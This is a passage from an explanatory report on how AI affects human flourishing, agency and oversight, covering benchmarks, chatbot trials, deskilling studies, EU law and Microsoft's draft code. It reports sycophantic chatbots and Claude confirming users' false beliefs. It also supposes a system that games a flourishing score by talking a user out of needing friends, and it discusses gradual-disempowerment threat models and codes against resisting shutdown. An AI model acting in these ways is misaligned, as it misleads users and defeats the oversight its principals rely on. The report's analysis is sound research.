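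Skytland and colleagues also graded the models by a Christian standard. Every model scored lower than by the general standard, by 17 points on average and by 31 points for faith. For a question from someone struggling to forgive a close friend, an answer that recommended forgiveness for one's own healing scored well by the general standard but poorly by the Christian one, by which an answer based on Scripture and prayer scored better. The gap is mainly evidence that a flourishing score depends on whose idea of a good life the judges apply.

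Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) covers 36 models tested in June 2026, the best of which scored 83 or 84 by the general standard. Five had also been tested in December. GPT-5.1's score fell from 83 to 79, and its accuracy on the factual questions about character dropped from 83% to 37%. GPT OSS 120B gained two points by the Christian standard, and the scores for some of its answers about faith rose from zero to the 70s and 80s. But anyone can download that model and run an identical copy for years, so the model is unlikely to have improved. Gloo acknowledges that the language models used as judges may have changed. A developer therefore can't be confident from a change of a few points that a model has become better or worse for anyone.

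Gloo also sells AI products, which gives it an interest in the results. In December, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with Gloo's own guardrails was the only model that did better by the Christian standard than by the general one.

Even a perfectly consistent judge could not show whether a chatbot improves its users' lives, because it grades only the answers. Suppose Daniel asks his chatbot whether he is isolating himself too much. It gives him an excellent answer, including a suggestion to ring someone from football. He feels better and carries on chatting until midnight. If he did this every week, every answer could score 90 while his relationships score fell from 7 to 4. The benchmark does not record whether he makes the call or what he would have done that evening without the chatbot. Hilliard and colleagues accept that researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether the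 advice helps them flourish.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, goes a little further than earlier benchmarks by testing whole conversations. It checked 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models for 809 kinds of behaviour. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' own learning. Most human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is reasonable evidence that the judge recognises the behaviour. But the users were simulated, so the benchmark can't measure effects on real people's lives, such as the loss of friendships.

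Benchmarks can still rule out bad models without the expense of a trial. If a model encourages a lonely teenager to drop his friends, the harm is predictable enough to reject the model. To learn whether higher scores predict better lives, a developer could randomly assign people to a model that scores 60 or one that scores 80 and ask them the twelve questions six months later.

### Trials with people

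*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger trials. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice).

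By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused either change. They mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

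The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. For a given amount of use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, though this advantage disappeared with heavier use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. These results could help a developer choose between designs, but they don't show whether people like Daniel should use a companion for two hours an evening, because participants averaged about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

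In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot sycophancy, which here means actively affirming whatever users think. In the main trial, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them.

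People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after their conversations than those with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their social lives away from it, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues linked the drop in satisfaction to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. Using the chatbot seems to have raised their standard for other people.

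Whether that counts as harm depends partly on what well-being is. If it means feeling happy, people who enjoy their friends less have lost something. An assessor who defines well-being as a list of goods, including friendship, might reply that the friendships themselves are as good as before. That would be wrong if people who enjoy their friends less eventually see less of them, which a three-week trial is probably too short to detect.

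The main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, so they are evidence against sycophancy, not against chatbots in general. They are most useful to a developer who has already decided to offer a chatbot and is deciding how it should talk to users. The difference of 0.19 points is small. A study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A popular app could easily recruit that many, but most clinics could not.

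In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, and those who chose it were more likely to say that their chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that selected its chatbot by user preference would therefore pick the version that left people in the main trial less satisfied with their social lives.

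### Why people's own verdicts differ from trials

In a survey of 1,025 Americans published in MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026*, 79% said AI had a positive overall influence on their lives. The figure was 64% for work and 67% for personal life, and about 4% reported a negative influence in each case. In the report, Poonsiriwong describes the survey as a pilot.

These answers can be sincere and still not match the results of a trial. Ibrahim and colleagues also relied on self-reports, but their participants only had to rate how satisfied they were, and random assignment let the researchers work out what the chatbot had caused. People in the MIT survey had to work out the cause themselves, which is much harder. A user whose flourishing rose from 7.0 to 7.3 knows that life has improved but can't know that it would have reached 7.4 without the app. A difference of 0.19 points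 is also too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

People may also judge a chatbot by how they feel just after using it, which is when the sycophantic one did best. And those who disliked AI may have stopped using it before it could affect their lives much.

The survey and the trials also cover different things. Someone asked about AI's overall influence may be thinking of several years of help with spreadsheets, medical questions and birthday poems. AI could improve most people's lives overall even if sycophancy makes the improvement smaller. The 79% is therefore little evidence that any particular companion app is harmless, and the trials provide little evidence that people would be better off without AI.

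Even surveys can give very different impressions. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports that most Americans think AI harms people's ability to form meaningful relationships. That question was about people in general, while the MIT survey asked about respondents' own lives. Many people may believe AI is good for them but bad for everyone else.

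Companies can use self-reports to decide which users to interview. If 4% of an app's ten million users said it had made their lives worse, that would be 400,000 people. Some of them would be wrong about the cause, but interviews could reveal a kind of harm nobody had thought to measure.

### Slow effects, other people and targets

Some losses take years to appear. *Optimising for Flourishing* gives the example of a user whose loneliness score stays the same while they have fewer people they could call when ill. The user may not discover this until they are ill. A developer could keep following the people in a trial, but over several years many in the control group would start using another chatbot, and the developer would probably have replaced the original product. Long studies are still worth doing, though their results may arrive too late to inform the decision that prompted them.

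Effects on people who don't use a product, such as students whose neighbours stay in with AI companions, are even easier to miss, because they can distort the trial. If researchers give the chatbot to a random half of the students in one hall of residence and average relationship ratings fall from 7 to 6 in both halves, the measured effect is zero, even though the chatbot has harmed both groups. They could detect this harm by giving the chatbot to every student in some halls and to none in others, but they would need many halls.

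Measures can also stop working once people have a reason to improve them. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen propose that AI systems could eventually pursue flourishing directly, by maximising

*R* = *α*Π + *β*F

where Π is a conventional goal, such as profit or engagement, and *α* and *β* set how much each part counts. Any real system would have to use a measured score in place of flourishing itself. A chatbot trained to raise Daniel's answers to the twelve questions could help him make friends. It might find it easier to persuade him that he doesn't need any, since the questionnaire asks only whether he is content. The paper warns against letting a system maximise the score regardless of people's rights or unacceptable harm, and its thresholds would help. But the same chatbot could also talk Daniel's score above a threshold.

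Benchmarks have the same weakness. A developer who wanted a higher score on the Flourishing AI Benchmark could train a model to add a warm sentence about family and purpose to its pension advice. The judges for relationships and meaning might reward that sentence, even though most people asking about pensions would skip it.

A company can make it harder for an AI system to influence its own evaluation by keeping the measure used for training separate from the one used to decide whether to keep the product. For a companion chatbot, the second measure could include asking users' friends, with the users' permission, whether they see the user more or less often than a year ago. The chatbot never talks to the friends, so it has less opportunity to influence their answers.

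## Agency as a test, and whose agency counts

Daniel could score high on all twelve questions and still have little say in how his life goes, which a test of agency measures and the questionnaire doesn't. Handing a decision to a machine can give one person more say and another less, so an assessor also has to specify whose agency the test measures.

### Agency, welfare, autonomy and control

Amartya Sen, one of the founders of the capability approach, distinguished agency from well-being in the lectures published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985). A person's agency covers whatever goals they value, including goals that do nothing for their own well-being. Suppose Joan, a retired nurse, wants to give a third of her pension to a refugee charity. Financial software with authority over her account saves the money instead, because she may need care in her eighties. She may well end up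 more comfortable, but she has lost agency because the software stopped her from using her own money for a goal she valued.

Autonomy is narrower than agency and concerns whether the values and reasons that guide Joan are her own. If the software flattered her for a year until she decided that charity was foolish, it would damage her autonomy even if it then carried out her new wishes perfectly. A prisoner, by contrast, may keep her own values for decades while being able to affect almost nothing outside her cell.

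Agency also differs from control over a machine. Sen distinguished control, where people operate things themselves, from effective power, where things turn out as they would choose because they would choose it. If Joan tells the software to send the charity a third of every pension payment, and it does so for ten years without further instruction, she exercises very little control but keeps her effective power. Her neighbour might be able to switch off every program in the house but have no money to give to anyone. Counting switches and overrides would therefore be a poor way to measure either woman's agency.

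### Who gains and who loses

Joan delegates decisions about her own money, so she is both the person who delegates and the person affected. In a clinic or a benefits office, these are usually different people. An assessor also has to consider the professional who used to make the decisions, and citizens collectively, who live under the rules the software applies and may want to change those rules.

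One person can gain agency from a system that takes it from another. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses NarxCare, which uses records of medication purchases to predict whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. The records can include painkillers for a pet, so a woman with a sick dog and a broken hip might look like an addict. Her doctor may know about the dog. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk losing their licence or being prosecuted, so many will be reluctant to overrule it.

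Officials gain a way to reduce opioid prescriptions, and if addiction falls, citizens may get something they voted for. But the doctor can no longer safely act on what she knows, and the patient loses the help of the person best placed to correct the mistake. Nobody has formally delegated prescribing decisions to NarxCare, since a doctor must still write every prescription, but the penalties give the system much of that authority anyway.

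Reducing a professional's agency can also increase a patient's. If the acne software lets someone get a cream at midnight without having to persuade a doctor, the patient gains control over treatment that the doctor used to have. This hardly wrongs the doctor, who had authority over prescriptions for the patients' sake. Joan's authority over her pension is for her own sake, so taking that authority away would wrong her much more. The doctor's loss matters more when it also removes a protection for patients, as it does with NarxCare.

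To add up these gains and losses, an assessor would have to decide how much extra power for an official makes up for a patient's lost say. It is easier to defend guaranteeing a minimum level of agency to the person the decision is about, such as being able to reach someone who can change the result. The assessor can then consider the other gains and losses as factors.

### Deciding to delegate

Handing over a decision can itself be an exercise of agency, as it was when Joan set up her payments to the charity. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) made this a principle in *AI4People*, a widely cited ethical framework for AI. They argue that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves and which to hand over, a model they call "decide to delegate". People may give up a decision for a good reason, such as a machine's effectiveness, but should be able to take it back.

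Delegation is an exercise of agency only if the choice is free. If Joan's bank closed the account of anyone who refused the software, her agreement would be little evidence that she chose freely. It also matters whose choice it is. A clinic's managers may freely decide to delegate prescribing to an AI system, but a patient with no other clinic within fifty miles has not made that choice.

The person also has to understand what they are handing over. Joan doesn't need to know how the software works, but she should know what it may do with her money, what it is meant to achieve and when it tends to go wrong.

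Finally, the person must be able to take the decision back in practice, and a legal right to do so is not enough. Joan has to remember how to manage her finances or find someone who can, and a bank has to be willing to let her. A pilot who has not landed a plane by hand in ten years can still switch off the autopilot, but may not be able to land safely without it.

In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green doubts that people could meet such conditions if they handed over nearly everything to AI. He argues that they would still choose their ends but could not reach them without AI, which might also start to shape those ends. He denies that such a handover would be voluntary in the sense of informed consent, and compares it to selling oneself into slavery, which others have a duty to prevent.

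The comparison is much too strong for Joan's payments, and Green accepts that depending on AI for a particular capacity is probably worth it in most cases. He worries about the total, because someone could sensibly agree to fifty separate handovers over twenty years without ever considering whether they wanted to depend on AI for all fifty.

### Competence and authenticity

*Autonomy by Design* is about professionals, such as doctors, judges and financial analysts, who use AI advice. Buijsman and colleagues look at autonomy within a particular area of skill, because a radiologist could come to depend on software for judgments about scans while running the rest of her life as before. They divide this autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgments in that area, and authenticity, which means the values behind those judgments are the person's own.

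Competence can suffer as soon as someone starts using a tool that gives no sign when it is failing. Staff running an MRI scan can see when a patient isn't holding their breath, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be poor. But an AI system may give a confident wrong answer about an unusual image, with nothing to prompt the radiologist to look again. Buijsman and colleagues argue that skilled people depend on doubt to know when to slow down. If the software's fluent answers suppress that doubt, the radiologist may make bad decisions by her own standards without noticing.

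For authenticity, they cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers had biased for or against social media. These people were more likely to take the position the model was biased toward, both in their writing and when the researchers asked their opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, compared with 30% when it contradicted their opinion.

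Buijsman and colleagues suggest that years of such help could change a professional's values without their knowing. They propose that a change in values is authentic only if the person could, in principle, become aware of it and judge whether it fits who they are. The long-term change is a conjecture, because the experiment covered only one topic over a short period. Junior doctors also pick up attitudes to pain and risk from senior colleagues without noticing, and this doesn't usually make their values inauthentic. But a junior in a large hospital meets many senior doctors who disagree, while one program could push every junior in the country in the same direction.

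Buijsman and colleagues would rather protect competence by giving people their own work than by having them correct a machine's. They describe a Swedish study of breast cancer screening in which a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and either could refer a woman for further tests. Screening became more sensitive, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill because she did not see the AI's readings. Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI when people and AI have to share a task. They also suggest protecting authenticity by adding small obstacles that prompt people to reflect, though they acknowledge that this idea needs more testing.

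### Scoring chatbots for agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test whether chatbots support their users' agency, which the Human Agency Scale doesn't measure. They define human agency as the capacity to "willfully shape" one's future by acting in one's environment, and they chose six chatbot behaviours that they think support it. For each behaviour, they used a language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model marked the replies out of ten, deducting points for each fault. The table gives the average scores of the 25 chatbots they tested.

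| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd but harmless value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out an error that the user did not ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
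| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models were not reliably better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for maintaining social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Companies' strengths also differed. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

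The scores for deferring important decisions conflict with the idea that people can exercise agency by choosing to delegate. In these tests, the user asks the chatbot to make a major decision, promises to act on the answer and gives a reason for wanting help, such as stress. Suppose someone has compared two job offers for a month, finds them equally attractive and would rather let a chatbot pick. A chatbot that picks one loses points, even though the person has decided to delegate. On the scores for avoiding value manipulation, by contrast, a chatbot earns points by doing what the user wants. An average of the six scores therefore mixes agency as getting what one asks for with agency as continuing to make one's own decisions.

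Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. Agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. The model that marked the replies reached 0.58 with the average human rating, so it was a reasonable guide to average opinion. But people seem to have quite different ideas of what supports agency, or some of them rated carelessly.

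Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a ranking or a target. Each test is a single message, so the benchmark can't show what happens to someone who asks a chatbot to make decisions every day for a year.

### What people hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper with two Anthropic employees among its authors, studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers protected users' privacy by having language models classify the conversations and summarise patterns. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. This definition is closer to autonomy than to agency, and the paper notes that someone can act very effectively on values that another person has pressed on them. It doesn't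 count deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself.

A transcript seldom shows what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found it in conversations where Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or called a partner "toxic" and told the user to leave. In others, Claude wrote every message of a courtship and said how many hours to wait before sending each one.

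The most common severe kind was potential for false beliefs, which appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. A company that tested its chatbot mainly on programming would therefore miss most of these cases.

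Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. The researchers found actions that users seemed to regret in 0.018% of conversations. For example, some people sent a message that Claude had written and came back to say "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't return to tell it.

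In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with signs of regret got fewer favourable ratings than average, but those in which someone had adopted a false belief got more. A company could therefore use low ratings to find some of the people who regretted what they did, but not those who were still deceived.

These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's classifications were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, from none to severe. A conversation that a person called mild would count as a match if the model called it moderate. The researchers also couldn't follow the same person across conversations. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, people had become more willing to confide in it, or different people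 had started leaving ratings.

### Skills that people lose or never learn

People can take a decision back from an AI system only if someone still has the skill to make it. The most direct evidence on whether AI erodes such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without the software after they had begun using it regularly.

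According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the software. A drop of six percentage points could mean missed cancers. But the study compared two periods and wasn't randomised, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

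*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using similar software. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before they used the software and 27.2% after. For less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss, though three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

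Despite their apparent disagreement, the two studies are both consistent with a moderate loss of skill, with odds of detection about 0.8 times what they were. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma without the software were 0.69 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), though it measured polyps rather than adenomas. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

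Beginners may never acquire a skill at all, as Tomašev and colleagues warned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who mainly had it write the code, though they may also have been keener to learn.

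The programmers took the quiz soon after a single task, so it doesn't show how good they would be a year later. AI assistance also doesn't always hold beginners back. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six doctors and linked training with AI to better colonoscopies later. Six doctors is a very small sample, but software that points out a growth when a trainee overlooks it could plausibly teach them what to look for.

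### When a lost skill is a loss of agency

People often lose skills without losing much agency. A driver who can't navigate by the stars, to adapt an example from *Who's in Charge?*, can still get wherever she wants with satellite navigation. Buijsman and colleagues make much the same point about programmers who can no longer write code alone but produce better code with AI than they ever did without it.

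Losing a skill is more serious when someone needs it to judge the machine's work. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but they are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to notice. AI systems fail in less obvious ways, so a programmer who can't find errors has to accept whatever the assistant writes, including code that does something she never wanted. This makes the quiz result on finding errors more worrying than a low score on remembering commands would have been.

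It also matters whether people will ever have to manage without the machine. If the colonoscopy software fails during a procedure, the patient depends on what the doctor can see unaided. The risk is lower when the hospital can postpone the procedure than in an emergency.

Relying on a specialist usually doesn't harm agency because, as Green points out, a human being still knows how to do the job. Joan may know nothing about tax, but her accountant can explain the return to her, and she can move to another accountant if she doesn't like the answer. If software replaced every accountant, Joan would know as much about tax as before, but she would have nobody to turn to if she doubted the software.

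People value some skills for their own sake. A translator who loves her work flourishes less if software takes it over, even if every translation improves and she keeps her salary. If she can also no longer tell whether a translation is faithful to what the original author meant, she has lost some agency too.

### Many reasonable handovers

Suppose a region has forty hospitals, and each wants software to read its scans. Each promises to hire radiologists from the other thirty-nine if the software fails. Judged separately, all forty proposals pass the test, because each hospital has a real possibility of taking the decision back. Ten years later, no hospital in the region employs a radiologist who reads scans, so none of them can keep its promise.

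*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar case about whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs soldiers, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

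If AI does most of the work, generates most of the tax revenue and runs much of the security apparatus, governments will have fewer reasons to care what people want. Citizens might still vote, but they would have little else to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction.

This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system involved does exactly what its owner asked. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fear falling behind its rivals. A remedy in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If the state pays an income to everyone whose job has gone, they can still buy food, but they rely on the state for that income and have less leverage over it because it no longer depends on them.

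Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out collective resistance. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives, which would likely lead to conflicts and reversals rather than a smooth decline.

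This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they begin. Resistance also depends on what people can still withhold. Radiologists have a great deal of power when they threaten to strike while hospitals need them, but they will lose almost all of it once software reads every scan. If Jedlička is right that people will resist, they are more likely to succeed by doing so early.

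The danger of extinction is much more speculative than the problem with the forty hospitals, which requires only that each one counts on the others. To detect such problems, assessors would have to track totals as well as individual systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important sectors. But they expect companies and countries to evade costly limits and acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

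For a narrower problem, a cumulative limit may be enough. Authorities that license water use from a river can consider how much everyone else is taking. Similarly, a regional health authority could require ten of its forty hospitals to keep radiologists who read scans without AI. No single hospital could make that rule, so citizens would have to act through the authority to protect their ability to change course. If the software was better than the radiologists, patients at those ten hospitals would get somewhat worse readings for everyone else's benefit. The authority could spread that burden by rotating the requirement among hospitals, or reduce it by having the software check each scan after the radiologist has recorded a verdict.

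## Whether human oversight keeps agency in human hands

Human oversight means that a person can check, correct, override or stop a system. A hospital that keeps its radiologists still has to decide which of these powers they will have over the software. Institutions that want to protect agency usually ask for oversight, which is easier to verify than agency itself. An inspector can easily check whether a doctor signs a clinic's prescriptions, but would struggle to find out whether its patients can direct their own lives.

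Oversight also gives people someone to hold responsible. Microsoft adopted six ethical principles for AI in 2018. It called accountability the bedrock of the others and concluded that AI must always remain under human control. But people can be answerable for decisions they had little influence over, as with the Utah physicians whose licences cover prescriptions they haven't seen. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame when a system they barely control fails.

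### What each kind of oversight gives

Requiring approval beforehand, as when a doctor must approve every prescription before it reaches a patient, is the only kind of oversight that can stop every mistake in time, and it is also the most expensive. It gives agency to the doctor, but the patient gains some only if the doctor asks what they want.

When people have the power to override software, its decision stands unless someone changes it. A clinic might hold each of the software's prescriptions for an hour so that a doctor can cancel it. If nobody looks on a busy afternoon, the software decides, so the clinic has delegated the decision even though a doctor could have stepped in. Moor argued that people should not always keep the power to override, because they may use it badly.

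Review on appeal starts only when the person affected asks for it. Catherine Taylor and the man who lost his housing benefit could both use it. It costs much less than approving every case, but it comes after the harm, and it misses people who don't know they could complain or are too ill or busy to do so. It also misses mistakes in people's favour, because hardly anyone appeals against those.

The power to stop an AI system applies to the whole system, so it is the best protection against a fault that affects thousands of people at once, such as an update that makes the acne software ignore allergies. It doesn't help one patient with an unusual problem, and a clinic will hesitate to use it if the clinic has no other way to treat people that day.

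The power to switch an AI system off and the power to correct its data can't replace each other. A benefits office might let its director switch the software off at any moment but give claimants no way to correct a wrong date of birth.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers decisions about a person, such as refusing a loan, that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. So where Article 22 permits automation, people mostly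 get a kind of appeal.

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. European data protection authorities anticipated this. Their guidelines, revised in 2018, require oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had dismissed drivers after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that in most of them the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

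The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In the case, a lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave the applicant without protection, because the agency would not be making a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

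The ruling makes the test depend partly on what people do with a system's output. If a bank's loan officers reject nearly everyone who scores badly, the score determines the outcome, even if the bank describes them as free to ignore it. By the same reasoning, a European version of NarxCare might count as a decision-maker if doctors almost always followed it, though the court dealt only with contracts.

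In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026) reports the objections of Dorothea Winter, an ethicist who spoke at a Commission seminar that June. Winter wants a right to human review of every consequential automated decision, whether a company or a public authority makes it, and a named person accountable for each one. Human review would help the man who lost his housing benefit more than a named accountable person would, if the reviewer could restore the money.

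The EU's AI Act approaches oversight through design. Under Article 14, companies that make high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
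- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all; and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exemptions for areas such as policing and border control. Under Article 26, the organisation using a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

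None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, they start on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a European benefits claimant has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

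Even when Article 14 applies, it can only make good oversight possible. A manufacturer can install an override button and warn about automation bias, but it can't give a benefits official enough time to look into a case.

### The advisers' statement and Microsoft's draft code

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that the EU should fully enforce the AI Act despite outside pressure. They say low-risk uses could go ahead faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards.

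The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. This would greatly help overseers. For example, a doctor who approves prescriptions needs to know which kinds of patients the software makes mistakes with, and the company selling it has a reason to be vague about that.

The statement's aims include safeguarding human agency, but DG Humana, an American educational charity, asks whose agency that means in *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). It imagines a housing clerk who is allowed to change any placement in a ranked list of applicants. She can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants can't talk to her. A rule could give the clerk every power in Article 14 without giving the applicants any more agency.

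Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which the company opened for six weeks of consultation on 14 September 2026, covers how a model should behave towards the people controlling it. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and must not hide their actions from human auditors. If a model can finish a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

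The draft also requires an agreed stopping condition for autonomous work. Once a model reaches that condition, it may not continue or restart until someone authorises it again. This is stronger than a power to override, because the work stops even when nobody is available to intervene. Text that the model finds in files or on websites, or receives from other AI systems, has no authority over it by default, so hiding instructions in a web page wouldn't give an attacker legitimate control.

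The draft is so far a statement of intentions. Microsoft does not yet train its models on it, and plans to revise it towards the end of the year and use the new version to guide development from 2027. The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the other models the company uses or hosts, so customers need to find out which model a feature uses to know whether the draft applies.

The draft puts the code first, the policies of the business deploying the model second and the user's preferences third. If the acne clinic used such a model, the clinic's rules would outrank the patient's wishes, which is reasonable when a patient asks for a dangerous dose. But "human control" here belongs mostly to Microsoft and its business customers, so a perfectly obedient model could leave patients with no say.

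### Does the overseer exercise judgement?

Both the AI Act and Microsoft's draft assume that people who can correct a system will do so when they should. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, challenged this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and found that they generally rely on people for tasks the evidence suggests people can't do reliably, such as noticing an algorithm's mistakes and judging how much weight to give its advice.

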